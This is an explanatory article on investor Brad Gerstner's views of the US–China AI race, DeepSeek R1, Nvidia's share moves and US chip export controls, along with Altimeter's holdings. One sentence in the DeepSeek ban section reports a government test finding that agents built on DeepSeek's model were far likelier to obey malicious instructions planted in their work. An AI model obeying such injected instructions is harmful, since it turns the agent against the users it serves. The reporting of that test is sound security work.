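# Brad Gerstner on AI competition with China, DeepSeek and chip export controls

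## Who Brad Gerstner is, and how the United States limits AI chip sales

Brad Gerstner is an American technology investor. He runs Altimeter Capital, which buys shares in listed and private companies, and hosts the podcast BG2 with Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist known for his years at Benchmark. On the podcast and on television, he describes artificial intelligence as a race with China. He wants the United States to win it by building faster and getting the rest of the world to use American chips and models.

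Since October 2022 the US government has limited which AI chips American companies may sell to China, and it has tightened and loosened those limits several times. People who favour tight limits think a shortage of good chips is the main thing holding Chinese AI back. Critics think a ban mainly gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a protected market. Gerstner's position is somewhere between the two. In 2025 he opposed selling China the GB200, Nvidia's leading system, but favoured selling it a weakened chip. He also has a great deal of money invested in the companies concerned.

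### Career and firm

Gerstner trained as a lawyer and worked at PAR Capital, a Boston investment firm, before founding Altimeter. WhaleWisdom's *ALTIMETER CAPITAL MANAGEMENT, LP*, a profile that draws on Altimeter's regulatory filings, dates the founding to October 2008. Altimeter has offices in Menlo Park, California, and Boston. In June 2025 it reported managing $12.7 billion for 23 clients. Equibles' *Altimeter Capital Management, LP* lists $18.75 billion from April 2026, using a regulatory measure of assets.

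Gerstner also has some standing in Washington. He led a campaign for government-seeded investment accounts for newborn children, which Congress created in July 2025 as "Trump accounts". BG2 gives him access to the heads of companies he invests in. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and its chief executive until November 2026, was a guest in October 2024 and September 2025.

### What Altimeter owns

Large American investment managers must file a list of their US-listed shares, called a 13F, with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The 13F leaves out private companies, cash and short sales, in which an investor sells borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall, but it is the best public evidence of what Altimeter holds. HoldingsIntel's *Altimeter Capital Management, LP's holdings in NVIDIA Corporation* shows that the firm first reported Nvidia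 shares at the end of 2022. Nvidia was Altimeter's largest listed holding at each date below from September 2025 on.

| Date | Nvidia shares (millions) | Value | Part of the listed portfolio | Copy of the filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 7.15 | – | – | MarketBeat |
| 30 September 2025 | 7.6 | $1.4 billion | 18.8% | HoldingsIntel |
| 31 December 2025 | 8.1 | $1.5 billion | 22.7% | HoldingsIntel |
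| 30 June 2026 | 9.4 | $1.9 billion | 19.2% | HoldingsIntel |
| 30 September 2026 | 10.0 | $2.3 billion | 22.2% | Agent402 |

The share count rose by about 40% in eighteen months. Over the same period Altimeter also bought and sold shares in other companies that depend on AI chips. Blarkad's *Altimeter Capital Management, LP* shows that in the last quarter of 2025 the firm bought $230 million of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips over the internet, and sold nearly all its shares in the chip designer Broadcom. By 30 September 2026 it also held $1.01 billion of Cerebras, which makes rival AI chips, and $654 million of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's. Together with Nvidia, these made up 38% of the $10.3 billion of holdings listed in Agent402's *Altimeter Capital Management 13F holdings*. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, among the largest buyers of AI chips, made up another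 24%.

Gerstner's account of the Nvidia position is hard to reconcile with these figures. On CNBC on 16 November 2026, he said he had cut it from a large holding to a small one over the year, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026) in *Brad Gerstner trims NVIDIA and bets $5 billion on Anthropic's IPO*. But the filings show the number of shares rising through 30 September. He may have sold in October and November. The next filing, due in February 2027, would show any such sales. He may also have had hedges in mind. *Billionaire Brad Gerstner's Altimeter Opened a $680 Million Tesla Stake* (Beren, 2026) reported that Altimeter had bought a put on the semiconductor sector, an option that gains value when chip shares fall. The September filing contains a $512 million line for a fund of semiconductor shares, which may well be the put.

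Less is known about the private holdings. Press reports in October 2024 named Altimeter among the investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round, and Anthropic named it as an investor in its September 2025 round. Neither company gave the size of Altimeter's stake. Gerstner told CNBC in the same November interview, "We're major shareholders in both," as quoted in Lange's *Brad Gerstner Says AI Is at Its 'Google 2005' Moment* (2026). He added that Altimeter was ordering $5 billion of shares in Anthropic's initial public offering, more than five times its largest previous IPO order. International Business Times' *Altimeter Plans $5 Billion Anthropic IPO Investment* (2026) also described a plan to invest. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). How much Altimeter received is not public, and it may have received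 less than it ordered, because banks usually cut orders back when demand is heavy.

Changes in chip policy can quickly affect the value of Altimeter's portfolio. When Nvidia disclosed on 15 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell its main product for the Chinese market, its shares fell about 7% the next day. If Altimeter still held the 7.15 million shares it had on 31 March, it lost roughly $55 million on paper. 24/7 Wall St. noted that in November 2026 Gerstner called new export rules a headwind for chip companies.

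Some of his interests conflict, though. More sales to China help Nvidia, while tighter rules could help OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with Chinese models and with Chinese buyers for a limited supply of chips, so a listener can't infer his opinions from his holdings alone. Still, he was seldom a disinterested commentator on Nvidia. On 13 November 2026, the day after Huang resigned, Gerstner published a letter asking Nvidia's board for a slow search that left room for "the potential return of Jensen Huang". Ya Libnan's *Nvidia board urged to consider ‘potential return of Jensen Huang’* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, quotes the request and reports Altimeter's holding.

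### Why AI needs these chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and using it mostly means multiplying them by other numbers. Nvidia's chips do many thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few.

Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text or images and adjusting its parameters slightly after each batch. This takes thousands of linked chips running for weeks, so the chips need fast arithmetic and fast connections to each other. When a finished model runs, its parameters stay fixed and it produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each token, which often takes longer than the calculations.

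That is why high-bandwidth memory matters. Manufacturers stack these memory chips and place them right beside the processor, where data can cross at several terabytes a second. Take a model of 70 billion parameters, stored in 70 gigabytes. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, reads 4 terabytes a second, so one pass takes 17.5 thousandths of a second, and a single user can get at most about 57 tokens a second. The stronger H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second and could manage about 69. In arithmetic the gap is far wider: the H200 does nearly seven times as many operations a second. The H20 is therefore a poor chip for training and quite a good one for running models. (Serving many users at once lets a chip reuse each read, which brings arithmetic speed back into play and favours the H200 again.)

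Software ties customers to Nvidia too. Programmers use its chips through CUDA, a platform Nvidia has developed since 2006, and two decades of tools and libraries depend on it. A company that moves to Huawei's chips, for example, has to rewrite and retune much of its code. But in the November 2026 interview, Gerstner suggested that Nvidia's CUDA advantage might be breached, citing what Anthropic had shown at its investor day, according to 24/7 Wall St.

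### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the chip export controls. It publishes technical thresholds, and a company that wants to sell a chip above them to a listed country must apply for a licence, naming the product, the buyer and the use. BIS consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy, then approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses it.

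The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on which review policy BIS applies. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant can show a strong reason to approve. It starts without that presumption when it reviews applications "case-by-case". Switching between the two policies can open or close a market without any change to the thresholds. BIS can also write to a single company to require a licence for a named product, effective immediately and without a public rule. Officials also have some control over how quickly applications are processed. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

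A US export licence permits a sale, but the Chinese government can still stop the chips at its border. Since 2025, that has mattered about as much as any US government decision.

### Sales to China since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration imposed the first broad controls. They covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links to other chips, as Nvidia's A100 and H100 did. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and so fell outside the rule.

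A year later, in October 2023, BIS closed that gap. It dropped the link-speed test and relied on a score for processing power, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Chips that scored 4,800 or more were controlled, and lower-scoring chips could be too if they packed enough power into a small area. One of those lower cut-offs was 2,400. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply. It does 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 2,368. Because the score didn't include memory, Nvidia could leave the H20's memory fast.

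The Trump administration inherited this arrangement in January 2025, together with the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide limits that it rescinded in May. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed, which the 2023 score had left out. Nvidia warned investors on 15 April of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In May it booked a smaller charge of $4.5 billion because it was able to reuse some materials.

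The US government reversed its position within three months. In mid-July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would follow. In August President Trump confirmed an unusual condition: Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in China. But Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security weaknesses in the H20, and they discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to late October 2025 came to about $50 million, very little for a company of its size.

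On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. Nvidia still could not sell them its newer Blackwell chips. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing H200 exports case by case, with security conditions. Huang had lobbied for the change for months (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

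For half a year almost no H200s reached China. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Deliveries picked up that summer. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the internet company Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips, and it allowed them to ship to Hong Kong, which has its own customs regime. James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the opening had come too late for Nvidia,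 since Chinese-made chips already dominated the home market.

Later sales were larger than those first batches. Reuters reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That would be about 80,000 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each. The sales equalled about 2% of the $108 billion in revenue that Nvidia had forecast for the quarter.

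On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier, and members of Congress were asking how restricted chips had reached China. A new BIS rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. These events may be connected to the decision, but they don't establish why Nvidia stopped shipping the chips or whether it will resume.

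### Who is speaking on BG2

Gerstner expressed most of his views on these events in speech, often on BG2, and written versions of his remarks need careful checking. The available transcripts were produced by speech-recognition software and don't label the speakers. At least one quotation website credits Gerstner with lines that, from their context, look like Gurley's. The topic does little to identify the speaker, because both men talk at length about China, Nvidia and open models.

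The recording or a transcript with speaker names settles most doubts about who is speaking. Without either, the wording sometimes identifies the speaker. Someone who addresses "Bill", or who talks about what "we" own at Altimeter, is almost certainly Gerstner. Without such a clue, an unlabelled line shows only that somebody on the programme said it. Dates matter as much as names, because the meaning of "the China ban" changed between May 2025, when Nvidia could not sell the H20 to China, and August, when the government had agreed to allow sales.

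## How Gerstner describes the race with China, and his reaction to DeepSeek

### What he means by the race

On 22 April 2025, in BG2's *Tariffs, Free Trade, Export Controls, H20 & Rare Earth Ban*, Gerstner said the United States had a "legitimate national interest" in staying ahead of China in AI and should not send China the GB200 or other leading chips. But he called it "a losing strategy" to think America could keep China away from frontier AI, meaning AI as good as the best anywhere. The speaker had just addressed "Bill", so the remark is Gerstner's.

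He also proposed that Americans should judge the race by whether their lead is widening and whether their companies do as well in AI as they did on the internet, a contest he thinks the United States won. He wanted Washington to put less effort into slowing other countries and more into speeding up its own, with tax incentives for chip factories and fewer needless regulations. He asked why a nuclear reactor costs four times as much to build in the United States as in South Korea.

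Gerstner measures the lead, which can grow because the leader speeds up or because the follower slows down. He accepts some slowing of China, since he would withhold the GB200. He therefore disagrees with people who favour tight controls mostly about which chips to withhold and how much attention the controls deserve. Many of those people hope only to delay China or limit how much AI it can run. Gerstner said in the same episode that even the more hawkish ones expect China to reach the frontier, so in his "losing strategy" remark he rebuts a stronger claim than most of them make.

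He returned to the subject on 4 June 2025, in BG2's *China, AI Immigration, Rare Earths & Chips, Tariffs, Markets*. He said America should "look at the lane ahead, run as fast as we can", and recruit the way a championship basketball team does, without caring where the players come from. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just announced that the government would revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections "or studying in critical fields". Gerstner thought it reasonable to target party connections, but the mention of critical fields alarmed him because AI is one. He wanted an "AI visa" for the families of Chinese researchers already in the United States, so that they would feel less pressure to go home. He added that he wanted no spies and that people had to come legally.

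Gerstner had seen a study suggesting that 40 to 50% of the best AI researchers in the United States were Chinese. The think tank MacroPolo, which classified researchers by where they earned their first degree, found that 38% of top researchers at American institutions in 2022 were Chinese, still more than the American share. Recruiting also fits the way he measures the race better than most policies do, because a researcher who moves from Beijing to California both strengthens the United States and weakens China.

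In June he also repeated a charge from David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, that some people who want to slow AI down were posing as China hawks to gain allies. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't affect whether the export controls work.

### Gurley's infinite game

Gurley dislikes the idea of winning. In the April episode he borrowed a distinction from James Carse's book *Finite and Infinite Games*. A basketball game is finite because it has a clock and a winner, while the stock market just goes on. Gurley thinks AI is an infinite game too, and said he didn't know what people meant by winning the "AI war". He saw no chance of stopping China and cited reports that the gap was shrinking. He argued that ideas spread too quickly, and that OpenAI itself had built on research done at Google.

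He had also been reading about the space race. He said American politicians of the time expected the first country to master space to control the globe from orbit, but that did not happen. He heard the same expectation from people who believe that AI will suddenly become vastly more capable and give its owner control of the world.

If they are right and AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up, and the race would end. If methods keep leaking out, a country has to keep working to stay ahead. Gurley didn't believe in the runaway scenario, and said that if it did happen "we're going to have a much bigger problem". Gerstner describes a lead that can widen or shrink from year to year, which doesn't depend on the race ending either, so his view is closer to Gurley's than his talk of a race suggests.

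Gerstner and Gurley agreed on most practical questions. Both thought the April 2025 ban on the H20 would help Huawei, and both wanted Chinese researchers to come and stay. Six weeks before Gerstner used his lane metaphor, Gurley made a similar comparison, saying that coaches tell young swimmers not to look sideways because it wastes energy. But Gurley doubted that export controls could work on a product sold in 120 countries and denied to one, whereas Gerstner still wanted to hold back the best chips. Gurley also distrusted federal money for industry, which he thought would lead to Washington picking winners. He worried more than Gerstner about escalation, and warned that bans and tariffs together could end in a shooting war.

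### DeepSeek R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, a model it had released the month before, with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on several tests.

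Headlines put DeepSeek's cost below $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which counted 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. That is about 2,048 chips running for 57 days. The total covered V3's final training run but left out earlier research and failed experiments, salaries and the price of buying the chips. It also left out the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. The $6 million is a fair guide to the cost of repeating a known training method, but developing that method cost more.

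Over the following weekend, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.5%. Investors feared cheap, effective AI would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, Fortune (2025) reported the next day.

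BG2 was already discussing inference, the running of finished models, before R1 came out. Its 11 January episode, *Market Predictions, Rates & Inflation, DOGE, CES, AI Compute*, came nine days before the release and had chapters on scaling inference and on reasoning models.

Gerstner's best-known reaction to the fall, "I Don't Think Anything Changed," is a misquotation in the headline of Insider Monkey's *Brad Gerstner on Nvidia (NVDA) After DeepSeek*. In the CNBC interview that the article quotes, he predicted that the world would be short of computing power for three or four years, and then said of the shortage, "I don't think anything yesterday changed that." He went on to grant that DeepSeek might make AI cheaper. The interview is probably the "Fast Money" segment of 28 January listed in Streetbeat's *'Fast Money' in Miami* (2025), since "yesterday" would then be the day of the fall.

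He was less bullish about the stock market as a whole. In the April episode he recalled telling listeners in late January or early February that Altimeter had cut its exposure because the world had become more uncertain and he expected share valuations to fall. He did not mention this in the CNBC interview, where he defended Nvidia, a stock Altimeter held.

### His argument about demand

After investors sold Nvidia shares because of DeepSeek, Gerstner told CNBC that the stock was trading at 24 times earnings and that "this isn't what bubbles are made of". If models like DeepSeek's did lower the cost of AI, he argued, people would use more of it and would need chips to run it. He had heard that DeepSeek itself was looking for more Nvidia-type chips to serve the users its popular app had brought in. He said there had been "a lot of hyperventilation yesterday and very few facts".

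The weak point is the assumption that cheaper AI will lead to more use. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked it in response to DeepSeek. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* explains that the paradox holds only if demand is highly price-elastic, meaning that buyers respond strongly to a change in price.

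Suppose a new method lets the same chips produce ten times as many tokens, and the price per token falls to a tenth. With an elasticity of 0.5, use rises about threefold, and the world needs only a third as many chips as before. With an elasticity of 1, use rises tenfold and the number of chips needed stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, use rises about 32-fold, and the world needs three times as many chips. Gerstner's forecast could be right only if the elasticity was above 1 or growth came from some other source.

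Huang, whose company sells the chips, offered one. Reasoning models produce many more tokens per question, and he told CNBC that such a model uses 100 times as much computing power as one that doesn't reason, according to NBC Miami's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang on why DeepSeek's new model will need ‘100 times more computing'*. In an earlier interview, he said investors had wrongly pictured AI as one big training run followed by light use, Fortune (2025) reported on 21 February. By then, Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their losses.

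Gerstner kept to his forecast. In April 2025, after President Trump's tariffs had driven the market down, he told CNBC that demand for Nvidia's processors was "off the charts", according to NBC DFW. In late August he said that computing power was still scarce and pointed to Google, where the number of tokens its models handled each month had risen from about 9 trillion to 980 trillion in a year. Insider Monkey's *Brad Gerstner Explains Why NVIDIA (NVDA) Will Keep Growing* quotes the figures. They show enormous growth in use but are a poor measure of demand for Nvidia, because Google runs much of its AI on chips it designs itself. Some of the growth also came from AI summaries that Google adds to search results whether or not users request them.

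In January, Gerstner doubted that 400 American companies would use a Chinese model "that you have to send your corporate data to". His objection applies to DeepSeek's app and online service, but R1 is an open-weight model, so a company can download it and run it on its own machines without sending DeepSeek any data. Within days of his interview, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their American cloud services.

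### What Nvidia's later sales show

Nvidia took in a record $130.5 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In the quarter that ended in October 2026 it took in $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year earlier, and data centres supplied about 93% of that, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Anyone who sold on 27 January 2025 because they thought DeepSeek had made Nvidia's chips unnecessary was wrong, as Gerstner said the next day. At least one year remains of the three or four he gave. We also can't tell from the sales how much of the growth came from cheaper AI, as he argued, and how much from better models or from companies building ahead of demand.

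Nvidia's results are much weaker evidence about export controls. The controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI, but Nvidia's revenue comes overwhelmingly from customers elsewhere. Licensed Hopper chips for China brought in only about 2% of that October quarter's total, so Nvidia could post the same results whether the controls had crippled Chinese developers or barely affected them. If anything, a worldwide shortage reduces the revenue Nvidia loses to the controls, because it can sell to others much of what it can't sell to China.

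### Why DeepSeek still needed chips

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation who discussed DeepSeek on a Just Security podcast, disagreed with the many commentators who took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. He thought DeepSeek's engineering was impressive, but that the company still needed chips despite its greater efficiency.

One reason is that Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. A model trained on H800s in 2024 therefore shows what a Chinese company could do with chips bought before that cutoff, but not how the company would fare after several years without new ones.

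Heim's other reason is that greater efficiency helps developers with many chips as well as those with few. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper he wrote with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown, describes both effects. A more efficient method lets developers with few chips reach a level that used to require many, and it lets those with many go further with the chips they have. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. If one company has ten times as many chips as another and both become five times as efficient, the first can still do ten times as much. Companies also need chips after training, to run experiments and serve users.

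Some of the best evidence for this reading comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers who used its models over the internet, because it was short of servers. That shortage also fits what Gerstner had heard about DeepSeek's hunt for chips. He used the story to defend Nvidia's share price, but it supports the case for export controls at least as much, because DeepSeek's trouble getting chips may mean the controls are hurting it.

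Still, a shortage of chips may have pushed DeepSeek to find its savings sooner, and it has also been able to turn to Huawei. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, described DeepSeek's support for Huawei's processors.

### A ban on DeepSeek models

By April 2025 Gerstner was worried about a possible ban on DeepSeek's models. He told Gurley he was hearing more and more talk of one, including a ban that would stop American cloud companies from offering the models, and he called it a slippery slope. Gurley had heard the same, and said that if America banned DeepSeek, Europe and South America would run on it and more engineers would spend their time making it work well on Huawei's chips.

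Senator Josh Hawley had already brought the idea to Congress. He introduced a bill to limit Chinese access to AI technology a few days after Nvidia's shares fell, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The bill would also prohibit imports of AI technology from China, which on a broad reading could include downloading R1. It had not left committee by the end of 2025, and it lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

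Gerstner had feared a ban that would stop private American companies from downloading DeepSeek's models or renting them from a cloud provider, but the restrictions that took effect in 2025 were much narrower. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices early in the year, and in December Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove it from its systems. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave a security reason for caution, reporting that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

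## Gerstner's case for selling American chips abroad

Gerstner is much more confident that the United States should sell AI chips to the rest of the world than that it should sell them to China. On the 4 June 2025 episode of BG2, he gave "huge credit" to David Sacks and to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, for repealing the AI Diffusion Rule. With global markets open again, he said, "the American AI stack can win around the world". The stack consists of American chips and the software, cloud services and models that run on them, and Gerstner wants other countries to build their AI on all of it. He called chip sales to China "a closer call".

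### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. According to Cooper (2025), in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule was meant to limit adversaries' access to what they need to build advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

BIS extended its license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. By Mondaq's count, 19 low-risk destinations faced few limits and 25 others, including China, were embargoed. The middle tier held the remaining countries, about 150, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The main limits on this tier, converted into H100s, were as follows.

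| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| A customer placing small orders | About 1,700 chips a year without a licence, outside the country's cap |
| All buyers in a country without special approval | About 50,000 chips from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if the government signed a security agreement with Washington |
| A local company with BIS approval | About 320,000 chips over two years |
| An American cloud company with BIS approval | No more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and at least half in the United States |

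BIS also restricted exports of closed-weight models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, as WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) describes. The restriction applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and open-weight models were exempt. About 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could do 10^26 calculations in 100 days, so a middle-tier country could have trained a model at that threshold within its basic cap if it put most of its chips in one place.

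On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would scrap the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Cooper, and promised a simpler replacement.

### Would the rule have helped China?

In BG2's June episode, Gerstner said the rule would have handed the global AI race to "the Chinese AI stack". He didn't explain how, but he had made a similar argument about tariffs in the April episode. He said that if Americans wanted other countries to run on US computing power and US models, the last thing they should do was anger those countries. He noted that Japan, South Korea and Vietnam were already negotiating with China. On this reasoning, a government that couldn't get enough Nvidia chips, or resented having to ask Washington for them, would buy from Huawei instead. Its programmers would then learn Huawei's software, making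 it more likely to buy from Huawei again.

ORF America's *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* likewise agrees with experts that the rule was hard to enforce, too broad and likely to push partners toward Chinese AI. The Council on Foreign Relations describes many middle-tier governments as furious, particularly Gulf states with close military ties to the United States.

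To win over angry customers, though, Chinese chipmakers would need a large surplus to export, and in 2025 Huawei was struggling to supply its home market. Most middle-tier countries had no plans for anything close to 50,000 H100s, so the caps would mainly have affected a few countries with big ambitions, such as the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India. Losing some of those customers over several years was a real risk, but a much smaller one than Gerstner described.

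Defenders of the rule were more worried about chips reaching China through other countries. A front company in a third country can buy chips and send them to China, and a Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre without moving any hardware. A national cap limits how much computing power China can get through any one country. They also wanted the largest clusters in countries whose governments the United States could trust, because whoever controls the building has some power over the chips and may be able to steal the models trained on them.

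Sacks thought people exaggerated the smuggling problem. In July 2025 he said stories about it made chips sound like "diamonds in a briefcase" when they were really "mainframe computers" (The National, 2025). That description fits Nvidia's newest systems, which fill a rack and weigh over a tonne. But an eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and fits on a pallet, and size doesn't matter to a Chinese company that rents the hardware over the internet.

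In November 2026 the administration Sacks had served accepted part of the defenders' case. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS cited the risk of diversion when it began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. All five had been in the Biden rule's middle tier. BIS also required licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Alibaba and ByteDance had been renting American-designed chips in Southeast Asia, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's Southeast Asia Chip Loophole Is Closed, and What Comes Next* (2026).

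The new rule has no national caps, and it exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the US from the licences for those five countries. It is closer to a revised tier system than to the free market Gerstner praised. The US government could have tried something like it in 2025 by moving India, Israel and Switzerland into the top tier and keeping limits only where diversion was most likely. That would have removed much of the resentment while keeping control of the riskiest sales. In June 2025 Gerstner discussed only the old rule and its repeal.

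### The Gulf deals

President Trump toured the Gulf in the week his administration dropped the rule. American companies including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google announced partnerships with Saudi-backed firms, according to *Government Updates* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In the UAE, Trump announced a joint 5-gigawatt AI campus. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, counting cooling and other equipment, the campus could run 2.5 million chips, far more than the Biden rule would have let any local company buy.

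Supporters of the UAE deal pointed to its security guarantees, and Sacks said he knew the Gulf states would honour them. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds significant gaps in governance and oversight, and recommends bringing the separate deals under one international framework. The first large approvals were much smaller than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared up to 35,000 GB300s (a newer version of the GB200), or their equivalent, for each of G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

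In the June 2025 episode, Gerstner was most interested in whether the Gulf could make chips. He said almost no leading-edge chips came from outside Taiwan, and that people expected the United States to have 15 to 20% of the world's capacity by 2030. That week he had seen a presentation about a joint plant in the UAE. TSMC would help build it, and the US government would have "some sovereign influence" over it. He said the plant could raise the American share to almost 40 or 50% in four years.

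That timetable looks too short. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, and the UAE has no comparable chip industry. The day before the episode, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told shareholders that the company had no plans for a Middle Eastern plant. Even if TSMC built one, its output would count as American only if the US government could direct it in a crisis.

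### The H20 and Gerstner's tax sum

In April 2025, soon after the US government stopped H20 sales to China, Gerstner called the question "a very close call" but thought the ban "self-defeating". He argued that Nvidia's presence in China had distracted Chinese competitors and denied them monopoly profits. He also objected to people "demonizing" Nvidia for selling a chip that met the government's own limits.

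Gerstner thought Nvidia's H20 chip was too weak to do much harm. Some American AI companies wanted to stop Nvidia from selling H20s to China, he said, but none of them would have bought the chips themselves. He also said Huawei's chips were already better. Huawei might need two or three times as many chips and as much power to match American systems, he said, but China had the electricity and was building nuclear plants quickly.

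These points are hard to reconcile. If the H20 was worse than what Huawei offered, Chinese companies had little reason to buy it, and selling it would not have kept them from Huawei. They probably bought it because its fast memory and ability to run CUDA made it useful to them. American companies could buy much better Nvidia chips, so their lack of interest is weak evidence about the H20's value in China. A chip useful enough to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia would also help them build AI.

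Gerstner also told Gurley that the ban would cost the US Treasury money. He estimated $15 billion of H20 sales, which would earn Nvidia $8 to $9 billion in profit and bring in $2 to $3 billion of tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the tax on those profits is $1.7 to $1.9 billion, a little below his range. The real amount would probably have been lower still, because US law at the time let companies pay about 13% on much of their income from foreign customers. At that rate, the tax would be just over $1 billion.

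The 15% share of revenue that Trump arranged in August would have raised another $2.25 billion on the same sales. But nobody had publicly proposed such a payment when Gerstner made his estimate in April, and later H20 sales were too small for the payment to raise much.

### Trading the B30 for rare earths

Rare earths are metals used to make strong magnets, including those in electric motors. China restricted exports of several of them in April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs. Gerstner said China mined about 60% of these materials and refined 90%. By June, car companies were warning that they might have to close factories.

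When Trump was about to speak to Xi Jinping, China's president, Gerstner said that in Trump's place he would give China access to a weakened Blackwell chip, which he called the B30, in return for rare earths. He wasn't sure that China would accept.

His description of the chip was largely accurate. He said Nvidia had removed the high-bandwidth memory and avoided CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging a processor closely with its memory. Reuters had reported both details on 24 May, along with an expected price of $6,500 to $8,000. Nvidia announced a "fully compliant" chip for China in July and sold it as the RTX Pro 6000D. In August, reports described a much stronger chip called the B30A, which had high-bandwidth memory. Gerstner's support for the B30 therefore doesn't show whether he would have supported selling the B30A to China.

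He said removing the memory made the chip less useful for training. The removal would also have made the chip worse at running finished models, which the H20 did well. Analysts expected the new chip to read about 1.7 terabytes a second. At that speed, the 70-gigabyte model described earlier could generate about 24 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 57 on the H20.

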